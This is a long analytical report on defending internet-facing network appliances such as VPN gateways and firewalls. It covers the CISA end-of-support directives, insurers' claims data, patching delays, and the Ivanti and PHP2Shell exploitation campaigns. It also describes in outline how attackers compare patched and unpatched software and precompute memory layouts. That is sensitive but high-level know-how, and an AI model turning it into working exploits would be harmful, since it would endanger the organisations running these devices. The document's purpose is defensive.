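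The best evidence for this step comes from Amazon's account of a Russian campaign that lasted nearly five years. Amazon attributes it with high confidence to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The intruders exploited a flaw in WatchGuard firewalls in 2021 and 2022, then flaws in Confluence, a document-sharing program for companies, and in 2024 a flaw in Veeam's backup software. Throughout, they also broke into devices that their owners had configured badly, often by leaving the management interface open to the internet. By 2025 this was their main way in, and Amazon saw them exploit flaws much less.

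Amazon believes the intruders used the appliances' own traffic-recording functions to collect staff passwords, which they later tried on the victims' online services. It inferred the collection, rather than observing it, from the delay between each break-in and the login attempts, and because the passwords belonged to the organisation's users, not the device. All the login attempts Amazon observed failed. Its security chief told The Record that the campaign hit more than ten organisations.

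Amazon says only that the devices "appear to be" misconfigured, and there are reasons for caution about that diagnosis. Amazon could see connections to the virtual machines on its cloud, but little of what happened inside them. From outside, an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in an exposed management interface can look much the same as one who guesses a weak password. Amazon also has a commercial reason to stress that its cloud was not at fault, though nothing in its account suggests that the cloud was.

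If Amazon is right, better code alone would not have kept these intruders out, and not every appliance break-in results from a software flaw. But makers also choose the default settings. A firewall that refuses management connections from the internet until an administrator allows them makes it much harder to expose the management interface by mistake. Whoever is to blame, closing that interface to the internet protects owners from both weak passwords and flaws in the interface's code.

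### Devices that have reached end of support

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support. The deadlines below are from the summary in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*, converted to dates.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
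|---|---|
| At once | Update unsupported software to a supported version if the maker offers one, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report every device they own that is on CISA's list of unsupported edge devices |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then, and extend the inventory to all other devices that are out of support or will be within a year |
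| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices that are nearing end of support and removing them in time |

The directive does not cover military systems, operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment) or cloud services that agencies buy through FedRAMP. CISA and its partners urge everyone else to follow it.

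A private company should follow the same steps, but faster. Eighteen months may be realistic for an agency that has to budget for hundreds of replacements, but some groups start scanning for a new flaw within days. CISA also sets shorter deadlines when it knows an attack is under way. In September 2025, its emergency directive *ED 25-03* required agencies to find all their Cisco ASA firewalls, check them for intruders and disconnect the unsupported ones within days.

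In November 2026 the US maker SonicWall told customers to replace its Gen 6 firewalls immediately. It will no longer fix even critical flaws in them. The Hacker News' *SonicWall Warns Gen 6 Firewalls Won't Get Security Patches* (2026) lists dozens of affected models, from small-office to large data-centre firewalls, and quotes SonicWall as expecting attackers to target them. SonicWall's reason is that attackers now use AI and automation to find unsupported devices and exploit them faster.

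SonicWall's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced fixes in April for three flaws that affected Gen 6, Gen 7 and Gen 8, so the generations evidently share code. The next time SonicWall fixes a flaw in that shared code, attackers can compare the old and new Gen 8 software to see what changed, then try to exploit the same flaw in Gen 6 firewalls, which will never get the fix.

For owners who cannot replace a firewall at once, SonicWall recommends turning off management access from the internet, and turning off the SSL VPN or limiting it to known addresses. It also recommends requiring a second login factor and resetting local passwords. These steps leave any flaw in place but let far fewer people reach it.

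End-of-support dates need regular checking because they vary by model and can change. SonicWall ended support for its virtual Gen 6 firewalls on 16 April 2026, according to its *End of Support Notification of Gen 6 NSv Series* (2026), and for several of the physical models on 1 August, according to its *End of Support Notification of TZ 400, TZ 400W, TZ 600*. It had already brought forward the date for a separate VPN product, the SMA100, to 31 October 2025, citing a rise in attacks on older VPN appliances. BornCity's *Early termination of support for SonicWall SMA100* describes a customer who had just renewed a subscription to September 2026. Ending support early was probably safer than leaving customers on a weak product, but it also left them with an unplanned expense.

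### Keeping or replacing the VPN

Some companies keep running a VPN gateway because nobody has checked who still uses it. If staff use it only to reach email and two or three web applications that have since moved to the cloud, the company may be able to switch it off. Otherwise it has three main choices, which differ mostly in what an outsider can reach before logging in.

| | SSL VPN | IPsec VPN with IKEv2 | Access broker |
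|---|---|---|---|
| What a stranger can reach | A web server on the company's gateway | Key-exchange code on the company's gateway | The provider's login service |
| Who installs the patches | The company | The company | The provider, except on laptops and connectors |
| What a staff login opens | Whatever the internal rules allow, often much of the network | The same | Only the applications that person may use |
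| Main drawback | A long record of exploited flaws | More set-up on each laptop, and some networks block it | Dependence on the provider |

IPsec is a public standard for encrypting traffic between computers. The laptop and the gateway use one part of it, IKEv2 (Internet Key Exchange version 2), to agree on keys and prove who they are. The gateway still has to read a stranger's first message, but it doesn't need a web server or login page for that. SSL VPNs have no common standard, so each maker designs its own. In 2021 the US National Security Agency and CISA therefore advised organisations to choose standard IPsec products over SSL VPNs. ITPro's *NSA and CISA offer new security guidance for VPNs* quotes their warning that non-standard features add risk "even when the TLS parameters used by the products are secure".

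Norway went further in May 2024. Its National Cyber Security Centre advised all businesses to abandon SSL VPNs by the end of 2025. Critical infrastructure and organisations under the national security act had until the end of 2024, according to SoS-VO's *Norway Recommends Replacing SSL VPN to Prevent Breaches*. TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* lists the steps. A business should set up IPsec with IKEv2, move its users across, turn off the SSL VPN and check that it no longer responds. It should then block incoming TLS traffic, the kind an SSL VPN uses, to the VPN server. Laptops should identify themselves with certificates, digital credentials that the company issues to each device. If a product can't run IPsec, the business should replace it, and mobile broadband is an option where IPsec is impossible.

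The Norwegian centre argued that IPsec gives attackers less to work with and administrators less room for configuration mistakes, but it did not promise that IPsec would be free of flaws. IPsec leaves makers less code to get wrong, though events since then show that they can still make mistakes in it. In June 2026 the Dutch cyber agency, NCSC-NL, warned in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Check Point Remote and Mobile Access VPN-producten* (2026) of flaws in Check Point VPNs that still used IKEv1, the outdated first version of the key exchange. A business that followed Norway's advice would have been using IKEv2. But WatchGuard had to patch two flaws in its IKEv2 code, in September and December 2025. Both let strangers run programs on its firewalls, and attackers exploited both.

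Fortinet has been removing SSL VPN from its firewalls, which settles for many customers whether to keep it. It first dropped the feature from small firewalls (Fortinet, *SSL VPN removed from 2GB RAM models for tunnel and web mode*). Then, in version 7.6.3 of its firewall software, released on 17 April 2025 (BOLL, *FortiOS 7.6.3*, 2025), it removed "tunnel mode", which carries all of a laptop's traffic, from every model. Larger models still have "web mode", now called Agentless VPN, which lets staff reach a few services through a browser. Owners who use it still have a web portal that strangers can reach.

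The change also complicates patching. According to Fortinet's *SSL VPN tunnel mode to IPsec VPN migration*, the upgrade does not carry over the old tunnel settings, so owners must build the new VPN first or their staff will lose remote access. In a reply on Fortinet Community's *SSL VPN tunnel mode support with FortiClient in FortiOS 7.6.3 and beyond*, a contributor suggests that a customer who needs the SSL VPN for two more years could consider staying on version 7.6.2. That might work while Fortinet supports the older version, but a company that puts off migrating for too long will have to choose between patches and remote access.

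Owners can also lose part of the benefit of migrating to IPsec if they use a pre-shared key, a secret that every laptop has in common. The worked example in Fortinet's guide uses one because it is simpler to set up. Staff still log in individually, but a thief who copies the key from one laptop has it for all of them. Norway advises using certificates, which avoids this problem. Another common objection to IPsec is that hotels and some internet providers block it. Fortinet has removed that objection by letting IPsec run over port 443, which ordinary secure websites use.

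A broker, usually sold as "zero trust network access", changes the route into the company's network. In the example of the engineer at home, the laptop would connect to the broker's cloud service instead of to the company. The broker checks the engineer's identity and the state of the laptop, then decides whether this person may use this application. A small program inside the company's network, called the connector, has already opened an outgoing connection to the broker, and the broker links the laptop to it. The company's network therefore doesn't have to accept incoming connections from the internet, and an intruder with the engineer's session token can reach only the engineer's applications, not the rest of the network.

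The broker's own service, however, does have to accept connections from anyone on the internet. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, researchers from the British firm AmberWolf demonstrated ways to bypass the login checks of two leading products, from Zscaler and Netskope. A flaw in a provider's cloud could expose thousands of customers at once, and none of them could inspect the provider's machines. But the provider can patch the whole service within hours, whereas the owners of 33,000 Ivanti gateways each have to install the patch themselves. That is probably a good trade for most companies. A company that a state particularly wants to break into should consider it more carefully, because it would be relying on a supplier that the same state has good reason to attack.

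### What insurers' claims data show

Cyber insurers know what equipment their customers use and which customers later make claims. The US insurer At-Bay found that in 2024, businesses running their own VPN appliances were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. The ratio was nearly seven for SSL VPNs from Cisco and Citrix, according to At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%*. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave* gives ratios of 5.8 for SonicWall and 5.5 for Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that another insurer, Coalition, found firms with a VPN login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident.

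The firms behind these ratios also differ in other ways, most clearly in size, which weakens the ratios as an argument for removing VPN appliances. According to the index in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), customers with revenue of $100–500 million had more than five times as many ransomware claims in 2024 as those under $25 million. Larger firms are also more likely to have a data centre with a VPN appliance in it. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports that Coalition also saw attacks become more frequent with company size.

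Firm size could account for a good part of the fourfold ratio. Suppose that VPN appliances had no effect on risk, and that half of the firms with an appliance were in At-Bay's largest size band and half in its smallest, while only a tenth of the other firms were in the largest. With At-Bay's 2024 claim rates, the firms with appliances would still have about 2.2 times as many ransomware claims as the rest. Size could account for the whole ratio only if almost all the firms with appliances were large and almost all the others were small.

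At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is, so a popular make doesn't look dangerous merely because many customers have it. That adjustment doesn't account for a firm's size or how careful it is, and a business that has moved to a cloud service may also have newer laptops and a better security team. The comparison group also combines firms that use a cloud service with firms that have no VPN. Some firms without a VPN may have no remote access to attack, so a company can't use the ratio to estimate how much safer a broker would make it.

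Investigations of individual attacks are better evidence of cause. Of the 2025 ransomware cases in which At-Bay could identify the way in, 73% began at a VPN, up from 38% in 2023. The attackers in those cases got in through the VPN, so it was more than a sign of a badly run firm. Not all the victims were careless, either. The Akira gang was behind more than 40% of the year's ransomware claims, mostly through SonicWall devices, and 60% of its victims had leading EDR software.

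We can't tell from these cases whether the gang would have found another way in. At-Bay's figures suggest that gangs switch routes. If the cases with no known entry point resemble the others, ransomware through VPNs more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while ransomware by all other routes fell by about half. The total rose by about a fifth. If most firms gave up their VPN appliances, the gangs would presumably look for the next easiest route, but a firm that gave up its appliance before the others should benefit in the meantime.

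Changing the product also does little about stolen passwords. Attackers used them to get in in 27% of Coalition's ransomware cases, compared with 38% for software flaws. A broker that accepts a password alone would still let the same intruder in, though to fewer applications.

The insurers' figures concern criminals, who attack whatever their scans find. Travelers' *Attacks on VPNs Help Drive Ransomware Activity to New Highs* (2026) describes attacks on SSL VPNs as the main tactical development of two consecutive quarters. State intruders often start with a list of organisations and look for a way into each, so the insurers' ratios don't apply to them. At most, the evidence supports the claim that a company that removes its SSL VPN closes a route that both criminals and spies use heavily, which should make it safer, but probably not four times safer.

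### Judging a maker

A company that keeps an appliance, or buys another kind, depends on the maker for years. Counting published flaws is a poor way to compare makers, because a maker that searches its own code thoroughly will publish more flaws than one that waits for attackers to find them.

Buyers can learn more from the kinds of flaw in a maker's products than from the number. If the same elementary mistakes keep appearing, the maker is probably fixing individual bugs without changing how its programmers write code. The three flaws SonicWall fixed in April 2026 were of long-familiar types. VPNCentral's *SonicWall patches SonicOS flaws that can bypass controls and crash firewalls* lists them as a failure to control access, a buffer overflow, and a path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the folder meant for it. All three affected both the newest generation and the oldest.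 A customer who replaces a Gen 6 firewall with a Gen 8 gets patches again but not an entirely new product, so the end of support is a good time to consider other makers too.

Buyers can judge a maker's candour by how it handles flaws that attackers already know about. In October 2025, attackers were exploiting a flaw in FortiWeb, a Fortinet appliance that protects websites. Fortinet fixed it in a new version late that month but published no warning until 14 November. Until then, customers who saw a routine update had no reason to install it quickly or to check for intruders. The argument makers sometimes give for quiet fixes, that an announcement helps attackers, is weak once attackers are exploiting the flaw. Buyers can look up a maker's past advisories to see how soon it told customers about exploitation and whether it said when the attacks began.

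Secure boot limits what an intruder can do after getting in. As the device starts, each piece of software checks that the next one has the maker's digital signature. In the Cisco ASA campaign of 2025, intruders altered the start-up code of certain firewalls so that their access survived reboots and software upgrades. Cisco found this only on older models without secure boot, which is some evidence that secure boot works. It protects only the files that the device checks, so buyers should ask whether those include start-up scripts and settings, which the BRICKSTORM intruders changed on other makers' appliances. Secure boot also doesn't stop anyone from exploiting a flaw while the device is running.

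Owners also need to be able to examine a device they suspect. In guidance published in February 2025, the British cyber agency and its partners asked makers to turn logging on by default, let owners send the logs to another machine, and provide a way to copy the device's memory and storage for investigation. On many appliances the owner still needs the maker's help to make that copy, which can take days. Some makers watch for intruders themselves, as Sophos does on its own firewalls. Before signing, a buyer can ask the maker to demonstrate a full forensic copy, since a maker that can't do it then is unlikely to manage it during a break-in.

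### The theft from F5

How well a maker protects its own network also affects how far buyers can trust its products. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered that state intruders had long had access to the systems on which it develops BIG-IP. They had copied some of the source code, along with internal reports on flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. A few of the stolen files described how particular customers had set up their devices. F5 said it knew of no critical or remote code execution flaws among the unfixed ones, and of no attacks that exploited any of them. Two outside security firms found no sign that the intruders had altered the code F5 ships.

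F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. In September, the US Justice Department had approved a delay. On the day of the announcement, F5 released fixes for more than 40 flaws, compared with six in its previous quarterly release. Customers could therefore act at once, but for over two months they had been unaware of weaknesses in their equipment that the intruders knew about. An earlier warning without patches would have let them close management interfaces and watch their devices more closely, though other attackers would also have learned where to look.

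CISA responded to the theft of F5's code with an emergency directive. According to FedRAMP's notice, the directive covered the hardware, virtual and cloud versions of BIG-IP, along with every F5 device that had reached end of support. Owners of unsupported devices would get no fix for any flaw the intruders found in the stolen code.

F5 eventually detected the intruders and described the theft in some detail. Other makers may have lost similar files without noticing, so the theft doesn't show that F5 is less safe than its competitors. Every maker has reports of flaws it hasn't yet fixed, and those reports are worth stealing. Customers can ask how long reported flaws usually wait for a fix and how many employees can read the reports. F5 also replaced its software-signing keys after the theft. Secure boot depends on the maker keeping those keys secure.

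### Pledges and laws for makers

CISA's Secure by Design pledge, launched in May 2024, is voluntary and has no penalties. Makers who sign it agree to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals: getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication, reducing default passwords, reducing entire classes of vulnerabilities, getting more customers to install patches, publishing a policy for dealing with outside researchers, keeping accurate public records of vulnerabilities, and making it easier for customers to find evidence of an intrusion.

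Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks were among the nearly 70 companies that first signed the pledge. Attackers have since exploited zero-days in products from all four. This doesn't prove that the pledge failed, because much of the code was written before it existed, but a buyer can learn very little from a signature alone. Any figures a maker has published on its progress are more useful.

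The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, applies to anyone who sells connected products in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products already on the market, including old appliances. A maker in Fortinet's position with FortiWeb could no longer lawfully wait weeks to report attacks it knew about.

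Makers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule. A theft like the one at F5 would arguably count, since an intruder can use stolen flaw reports against every device they describe. The authorities would then know within days, but customers might wait longer because the Act lets the authorities delay passing on sensitive details.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. At the time of sale, they will have to state the month and year when support ends. Firewalls will need an outside assessment, while VPN makers can assess their own products if they follow the EU's harmonised standards. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5%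 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These design and support rules do not apply to an appliance sold before that date unless the maker substantially changes it. A firewall bought in 2026 may well stay in service into the 2030s, so a buyer who wants a guaranteed support date, secure defaults or forensic access has to write them into the purchase contract.

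## Patching before a flaw is exploited

Once a company has decided which appliances to keep, it has to install their patches before anyone exploits the flaws. Google's best-known estimate, of the mean "time to exploit", seems to suggest that this is already impossible. Time to exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. According to Kutscher, the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

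### What the average hides

The mean time from patch to exploitation can be minus 7 days even if intruders exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The ten figures add up to minus 70, so the mean is minus 7. A company that installed every patch within nine days would have been in time for nine of the ten flaws.

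The mean time-to-exploit can also understate the danger. In 2023 it was five days after a patch's release, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. But *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, by Google community manager matthewnichols (2024), reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Google studied for that year (about 70%) as zero-days, and only 41 after a patch existed.

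CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* reports that attackers had exploited 12% of the 41 known flaws within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A company that always patched within a week would have patched about 71% of these flaws before the first attack, compared with 44% if it took a month.

The mean has fallen partly because zero-days make up more of the total than in the years before 2023, when their share was 61% or 62%. It has also fallen because fewer known flaws are first exploited very late. In earlier years, at least a quarter of known flaws went more than six months before anyone exploited them, but only two of the 41 did in 2023. When a quarter of known flaws take 180 days or more, they add at least 45 days to the average for known flaws, so having far fewer of them lowers the mean a good deal. That change makes almost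 no difference to a company that patches within a month.

The latest figures are probably also a little too low. A flaw patched in late 2025 but first attacked in late 2026 could not appear in an annual report published in between. The dates are uncertain too, because victims often don't publish the date of an attack or give only the month or quarter. Investigators can also identify the wrong flaw. *Zyxel Switch Hacks Blamed on Patched Flaw Actually Exploited a Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) describes attacks on network switches that investigators first attributed to a flaw with a patch. Such a correction can turn a positive number in the data into a negative one.

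Other counts find fewer zero-days than Google does. The security firm VulnCheck looked at 884 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025 and found that attacks on nearly a third of them began on or before the day the flaw became public. Owners had at least some warning about the remaining flaws, about two-thirds of the total.

Fast patching also helps against zero-days, because time to exploit measures only when the first attack happens, and other groups may attack later. Kutscher reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch of April 2025, and that six more began afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before and three after. Both flaws were in server software, but other groups follow the first in much the same way on edge appliances. A company that the first groups did not attack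 could still keep out the later ones by patching quickly. This helps a defence firm or an AI developer less, because it is more likely to be among the first targets.

### How long owners take

Most owners take much longer than a week to patch. The median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. If both figures describe the same flaws, the median must cover only those that were fully fixed, so the typical delay across all the flaws is longer than 43 days.

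Tenable, which supplied data for Verizon's 2025 report, says owners fully fixed 54% of flaws in a sample of 17 on edge devices, close to the 53% that Fisher cites.

Tenable's data on its own customers show longer delays. Those with Citrix products took a median of 461 days to patch, and 71% of the affected customers still had unpatched Citrix flaws after a year. Across all products, customers took a median of 146 days to patch the flaws Tenable ranks as high priority, compared with 122 for the rest. For the 52 edge flaws on the high-priority list, the gap was only eight days and could easily be due to chance. So it is unclear whether owners fix urgent edge flaws more slowly than others, but there is no sign that they fix them faster.

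Companies are slow to patch edge devices mainly because of the downtime. A laptop can install an update overnight without anyone noticing, but a VPN gateway normally has to restart to load new system software, which disconnects everyone working remotely. If the device is also the firewall, a whole office may go offline. Companies therefore want a manager's approval, an agreed time outside working hours and an engineer on hand in case the device doesn't restart, and each of these adds days.

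Tenable mentions other obstacles to patching. IT departments usually send out patches through a small program on each computer. Appliances cannot run that program, so an engineer often has to install and check the update by hand. Some owners have let the support contract lapse. An update can also change how the device works, as when Fortinet removed SSL VPN.

A company can avoid much of the downtime from patching by running two gateways as a pair. Engineers patch one while the other carries the traffic, then swap them. Some staff may have to log in again, but the company doesn't have to delay the patch until a weekend. The second device costs money, though probably less than a break-in.

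### The Ivanti flaw that looked harmless

In early 2025 the difference between a fast and an average owner decided who was exposed to a Chinese espionage campaign. The flaw was CVE-2025-22457, the buffer overflow in Ivanti's Connect Secure gateway mentioned earlier. (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded flaws.)

CyberScoop's *China-backed espionage group hits Ivanti customers again* reports that Ivanti fixed CVE-2025-22457 on 11 February, in version 22.7R2.6, but did not announce it as a security flaw until 3 April. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) quotes Ivanti's explanation that it had "initially identified" the flaw as a product bug. An intruder could overflow the memory only with a limited set of characters, which seemed enough to crash the gateway but not to take it over.

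UNC5221 managed to exploit the flaw. In *Suspected China-Nexus Threat Actor Actively Exploiting Critical Ivanti Connect Secure Vulnerability*, Wolfram, Edie and colleagues (2025), Google investigators who worked with Ivanti on the case, think the group probably studied the February patch and worked out, "through a complicated process", how to run programs on gateways that lacked it. A Rapid7 researcher later did the same within a week of the announcement and also found it difficult. Ivanti's first judgement of the flaw was understandable, but a poor basis for deciding how urgently customers needed the update.

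| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Ivanti ends support for Pulse Connect Secure 9.1, an older gateway with the same flaw |
| 11 February 2025 | Ivanti releases the fixed version of Connect Secure |
| Mid-March | First known attacks, by UNC5221 |
| 3 April | Ivanti announces the flaw and the attacks |
| 4 April | CISA publishes instructions for owners |
| 19 and 21 April | Patches due for two related products, ZTA Gateways and Policy Secure |

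Four firms with different habits would have fared quite differently. The dates below take "mid-March" as 15 March.

| When the firm patches | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 days | 25 February | Safe, with 18 days to spare |
| After 32 days, Verizon's earlier median | 15 March | Patched at about the time the attacks began |
| After 43 days, Verizon's latest median | 26 March | Exposed for about 11 days |
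| On the day of the announcement | 3 April | Exposed for about 19 days |

An exposed firm has not necessarily been broken into, and Ivanti said that intruders had attacked only a "limited number of customers". But the firms in the second row and the last two rows could not rule out a break-in. CISA's *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025) urged everyone who had not updated by 28 February to look for intruders. That cut-off is about two weeks before the first known attack, which sensibly allows for earlier attacks that nobody saw. The firm that patched in 14 days avoided the attacks and did not need to look for intruders.

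Until 3 April, this flaw had no public warning and no patching deadline from CISA. A security team that ranks patches by severity would have treated the patch as a routine bug fix and put it behind those for high-scoring flaws. That January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to patch another Ivanti flaw within a week, the shortest deadline since it created its catalogue, according to The Record's *Chinese spies targeting new Ivanti vulnerability, Mandiant says*. A similar deadline for this flaw in February would have expired on the 18th, almost a month before UNC5221's first known attack on it.

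An announcement in February would also have helped other attackers find the flaw, but UNC5221 could find it without one by comparing the old and new versions. Ivanti's silence mainly left customers unaware of a danger that the most capable attackers could find anyway. Fortinet knew of attacks on FortiWeb and hid them for a time, but there is no evidence that Ivanti did the same.

Owners can't count on the maker to judge a flaw correctly. The safest habit is to treat every update for an internet-facing appliance as a security patch, whatever the release notes say, and to install it within two weeks at most. Updates that fix crashes in code that strangers can reach deserve particular suspicion, because many crashes are memory errors that a skilled attacker can use to do more than cause a crash. Even two weeks will sometimes be too long, because attackers exploited 29% of the known flaws in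 Google's 2023 sample within one week.

Prompt patching would not have helped owners of Pulse Connect Secure, which UNC5221 also attacked, because Ivanti never fixed the flaw in that product. Its support had ended six weeks before the patch for supported products came out.

The case also shows that time to exploit depends on the date it is counted from. Wolfram and colleagues call CVE-2025-22457 an n-day because a patch already existed. Its time to exploit was about 32 days counted from the patch, but about minus 19 days counted from the announcement, because exploitation began before the flaw was announced. Google's own annual report appears to count from the announcement, since it says UNC5221 exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months, and this flaw seems to be one of them.

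### PHP2Shell and borrowed code

Many owners could not have patched in time to stop the PHP2Shell attacks of October and November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026), details of the two PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, before the planned announcement, and the PHP project released an emergency patch the next day.

Owners of ordinary web servers could install that patch as soon as it was available for their operating system, but firewall owners had to wait because only the maker can replace the PHP inside a firewall. The maker has to find out which of its products contain the faulty code, add the fix, test the result and release a new version before owners can start to plan the downtime.

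Vendors needed time even to identify which products were affected, so some owners did not know at first whether they had a problem. On 22 October, the day after the PHP patch, Palo Alto Networks confirmed that the flaws affected every version of its firewall software, PAN-OS, but it had no fixed version to offer. Fortinet had cleared 12 products, including its main firewalls, and was still checking another 12. Cisco was checking 31 products and services (Zorz, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*).

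*「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), from the Japanese news site Security NEXT, reported that by 26 October Palo Alto Networks had fixes for only some versions of PAN-OS and expected to release the rest by the 30th. But intruders were already inside some firewalls. Palo Alto Networks confirmed the attacks on 28 October, and *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reported Dream's findings about the intruder whose files Dream had recovered.

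That intruder had prepared with some care. PHP2Shell is hard to exploit reliably on an ordinary server because the attacker needs to know where certain pieces of code sit in memory. Operating systems shuffle these positions each time a program starts, and the layout also depends on the build of PHP. Millions of web servers run slightly different builds. The first exploit that VulnCheck confirmed could defeat the shuffling on common server processors worked against only one build.

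Every firewall on the same version of PAN-OS, by contrast, has an identical copy. The Hacker News describes how the intruder obtained the software, decrypted it, extracted the PHP files and worked out the memory layout for nine versions in advance. The intruder still had to overcome the shuffling on each device, but now knew what to look for. Another protection limited what the intruder could do after getting in through PHP, so the intruder also used Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), to gain full control. In all, the intruder took control of 24 firewalls and one management server.

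By contrast, no one had broken into a WordPress site this way by 30 October, according to Arghire, even though more than 22 million PHP installations were potentially open to attack. The identical software on appliances convincingly explains much of this difference, though perhaps not all of it. Website owners could also get a patch sooner, and a spy has more reason to prepare an attack on a government firewall than on a blog.

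The PHP inside PAN-OS was also out of date. PAN-OS included versions 8.0.30 and 7.4.33, according to The Hacker News. The PHP project no longer issues security updates for version 8.1 or earlier. Palo Alto Networks therefore had to adapt the fix to old code or move to a newer version of PHP, either of which takes longer than applying a finished patch to a supported version.

The delays continued long after the first attacks. On 20 November, 30 days after the PHP patch, seven makers, including Fortinet, Juniper and Siemens, still had no complete fix for some products, according to ThreatRoundup. The PHP project had published another 18 advisories the day before, so some makers would soon have to start patching again. Palo Alto Networks also had to fix Fragnesia separately. It had released that patch by 26 November, as Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo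 Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026) notes, and by then attackers were using the same pair of flaws against other exposed firewalls.

Eclypsium found that 33 of 38 advisories on exploited flaws over five weeks concerned borrowed code, mainly PHP, the web software Node.js and the remote-login program OpenSSH. This suggests that the problem is general.

That share of 87% probably overstates how often borrowed code is to blame over a longer period. Eclypsium counted advisories, so a flaw in PHP counts once for every maker that issues an advisory about it, while a flaw in Ivanti's own code counts only once. The five weeks also happened to include PHP2Shell. CVE-2025-22457 and many of the other flaws in the campaigns since 2019 were in the makers' own code. The count does show how many makers' patches an owner with a mixed set of appliances may have to wait for after a single flaw.

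PHP2Shell also complicates the definition of a zero-day. The flaw was known in PHP from 21 October, but it remained a zero-day for nine more days for a firewall owner whose new version arrived on the 30th. A statistic that counts from PHP's patch would include those nine days as time to respond, even though the owner had no patch to install.

Buyers can reduce the wait a little by asking makers for a list of the open-source components in each product, usually called a software bill of materials. An owner can then see within minutes of an announcement which devices probably contain the flaw, and restrict access to them before the maker finishes checking. The list also shows whether the maker is still shipping software that is no longer maintained.

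### How AI changed the race in 2026

AI has had its clearest effect on finding flaws. Researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). ThreatRoundup reports that Fortinet's updates that month fixed a batch of bugs that AI models had found. Finding these flaws before attackers do helps customers in the long run, but each fix is another update to install.

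In May, Tenable warned that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might find flaws faster than organisations could patch them. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

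There is less evidence about how far AI has sped up attacks. Kutscher writes that Google's investigators did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. TrendAI saw AI-improved exploits in 2026, and the PHP2Shell intruder installed Claude Code. Both suggest that AI may be speeding up attacks, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the work on the nine PAN-OS versions a model did. Models do this kind of work well, since it involves reading a lot of compiled code and repeating the same analysis for each version.

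Comparing a patched version with an old one is similar work, and a small gain in speed would matter here. UNC5221 took at most about 32 days to turn Ivanti's February patch into an attack. If AI had halved that time, a firm that patched in 14 days would have finished two days before the attack was ready, while one that took 32 days would have been exposed for 16.

The same tools can help makers. With a model that can work out how to exploit a supposed crash bug, Ivanti could have learned in February that the flaw was serious. Makers can also use AI to find borrowed code in their products and prepare fixes sooner. But AI does much less to shorten the time owners spend waiting for approval and for a free evening to install the update. Unless companies change how they schedule appliance updates, attackers are likely to gain more from the extra speed than owners do.

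### When there is no patch

A company that learns of an unpatched flaw should first find out which part of the appliance contains it and whether outsiders can reach that part. The attackers who targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls got in through management interfaces that were open to the internet. On 22 October, owners who had already closed those interfaces were far safer than any patch could have made them, and the others could close theirs in a few minutes without interrupting anyone's work.

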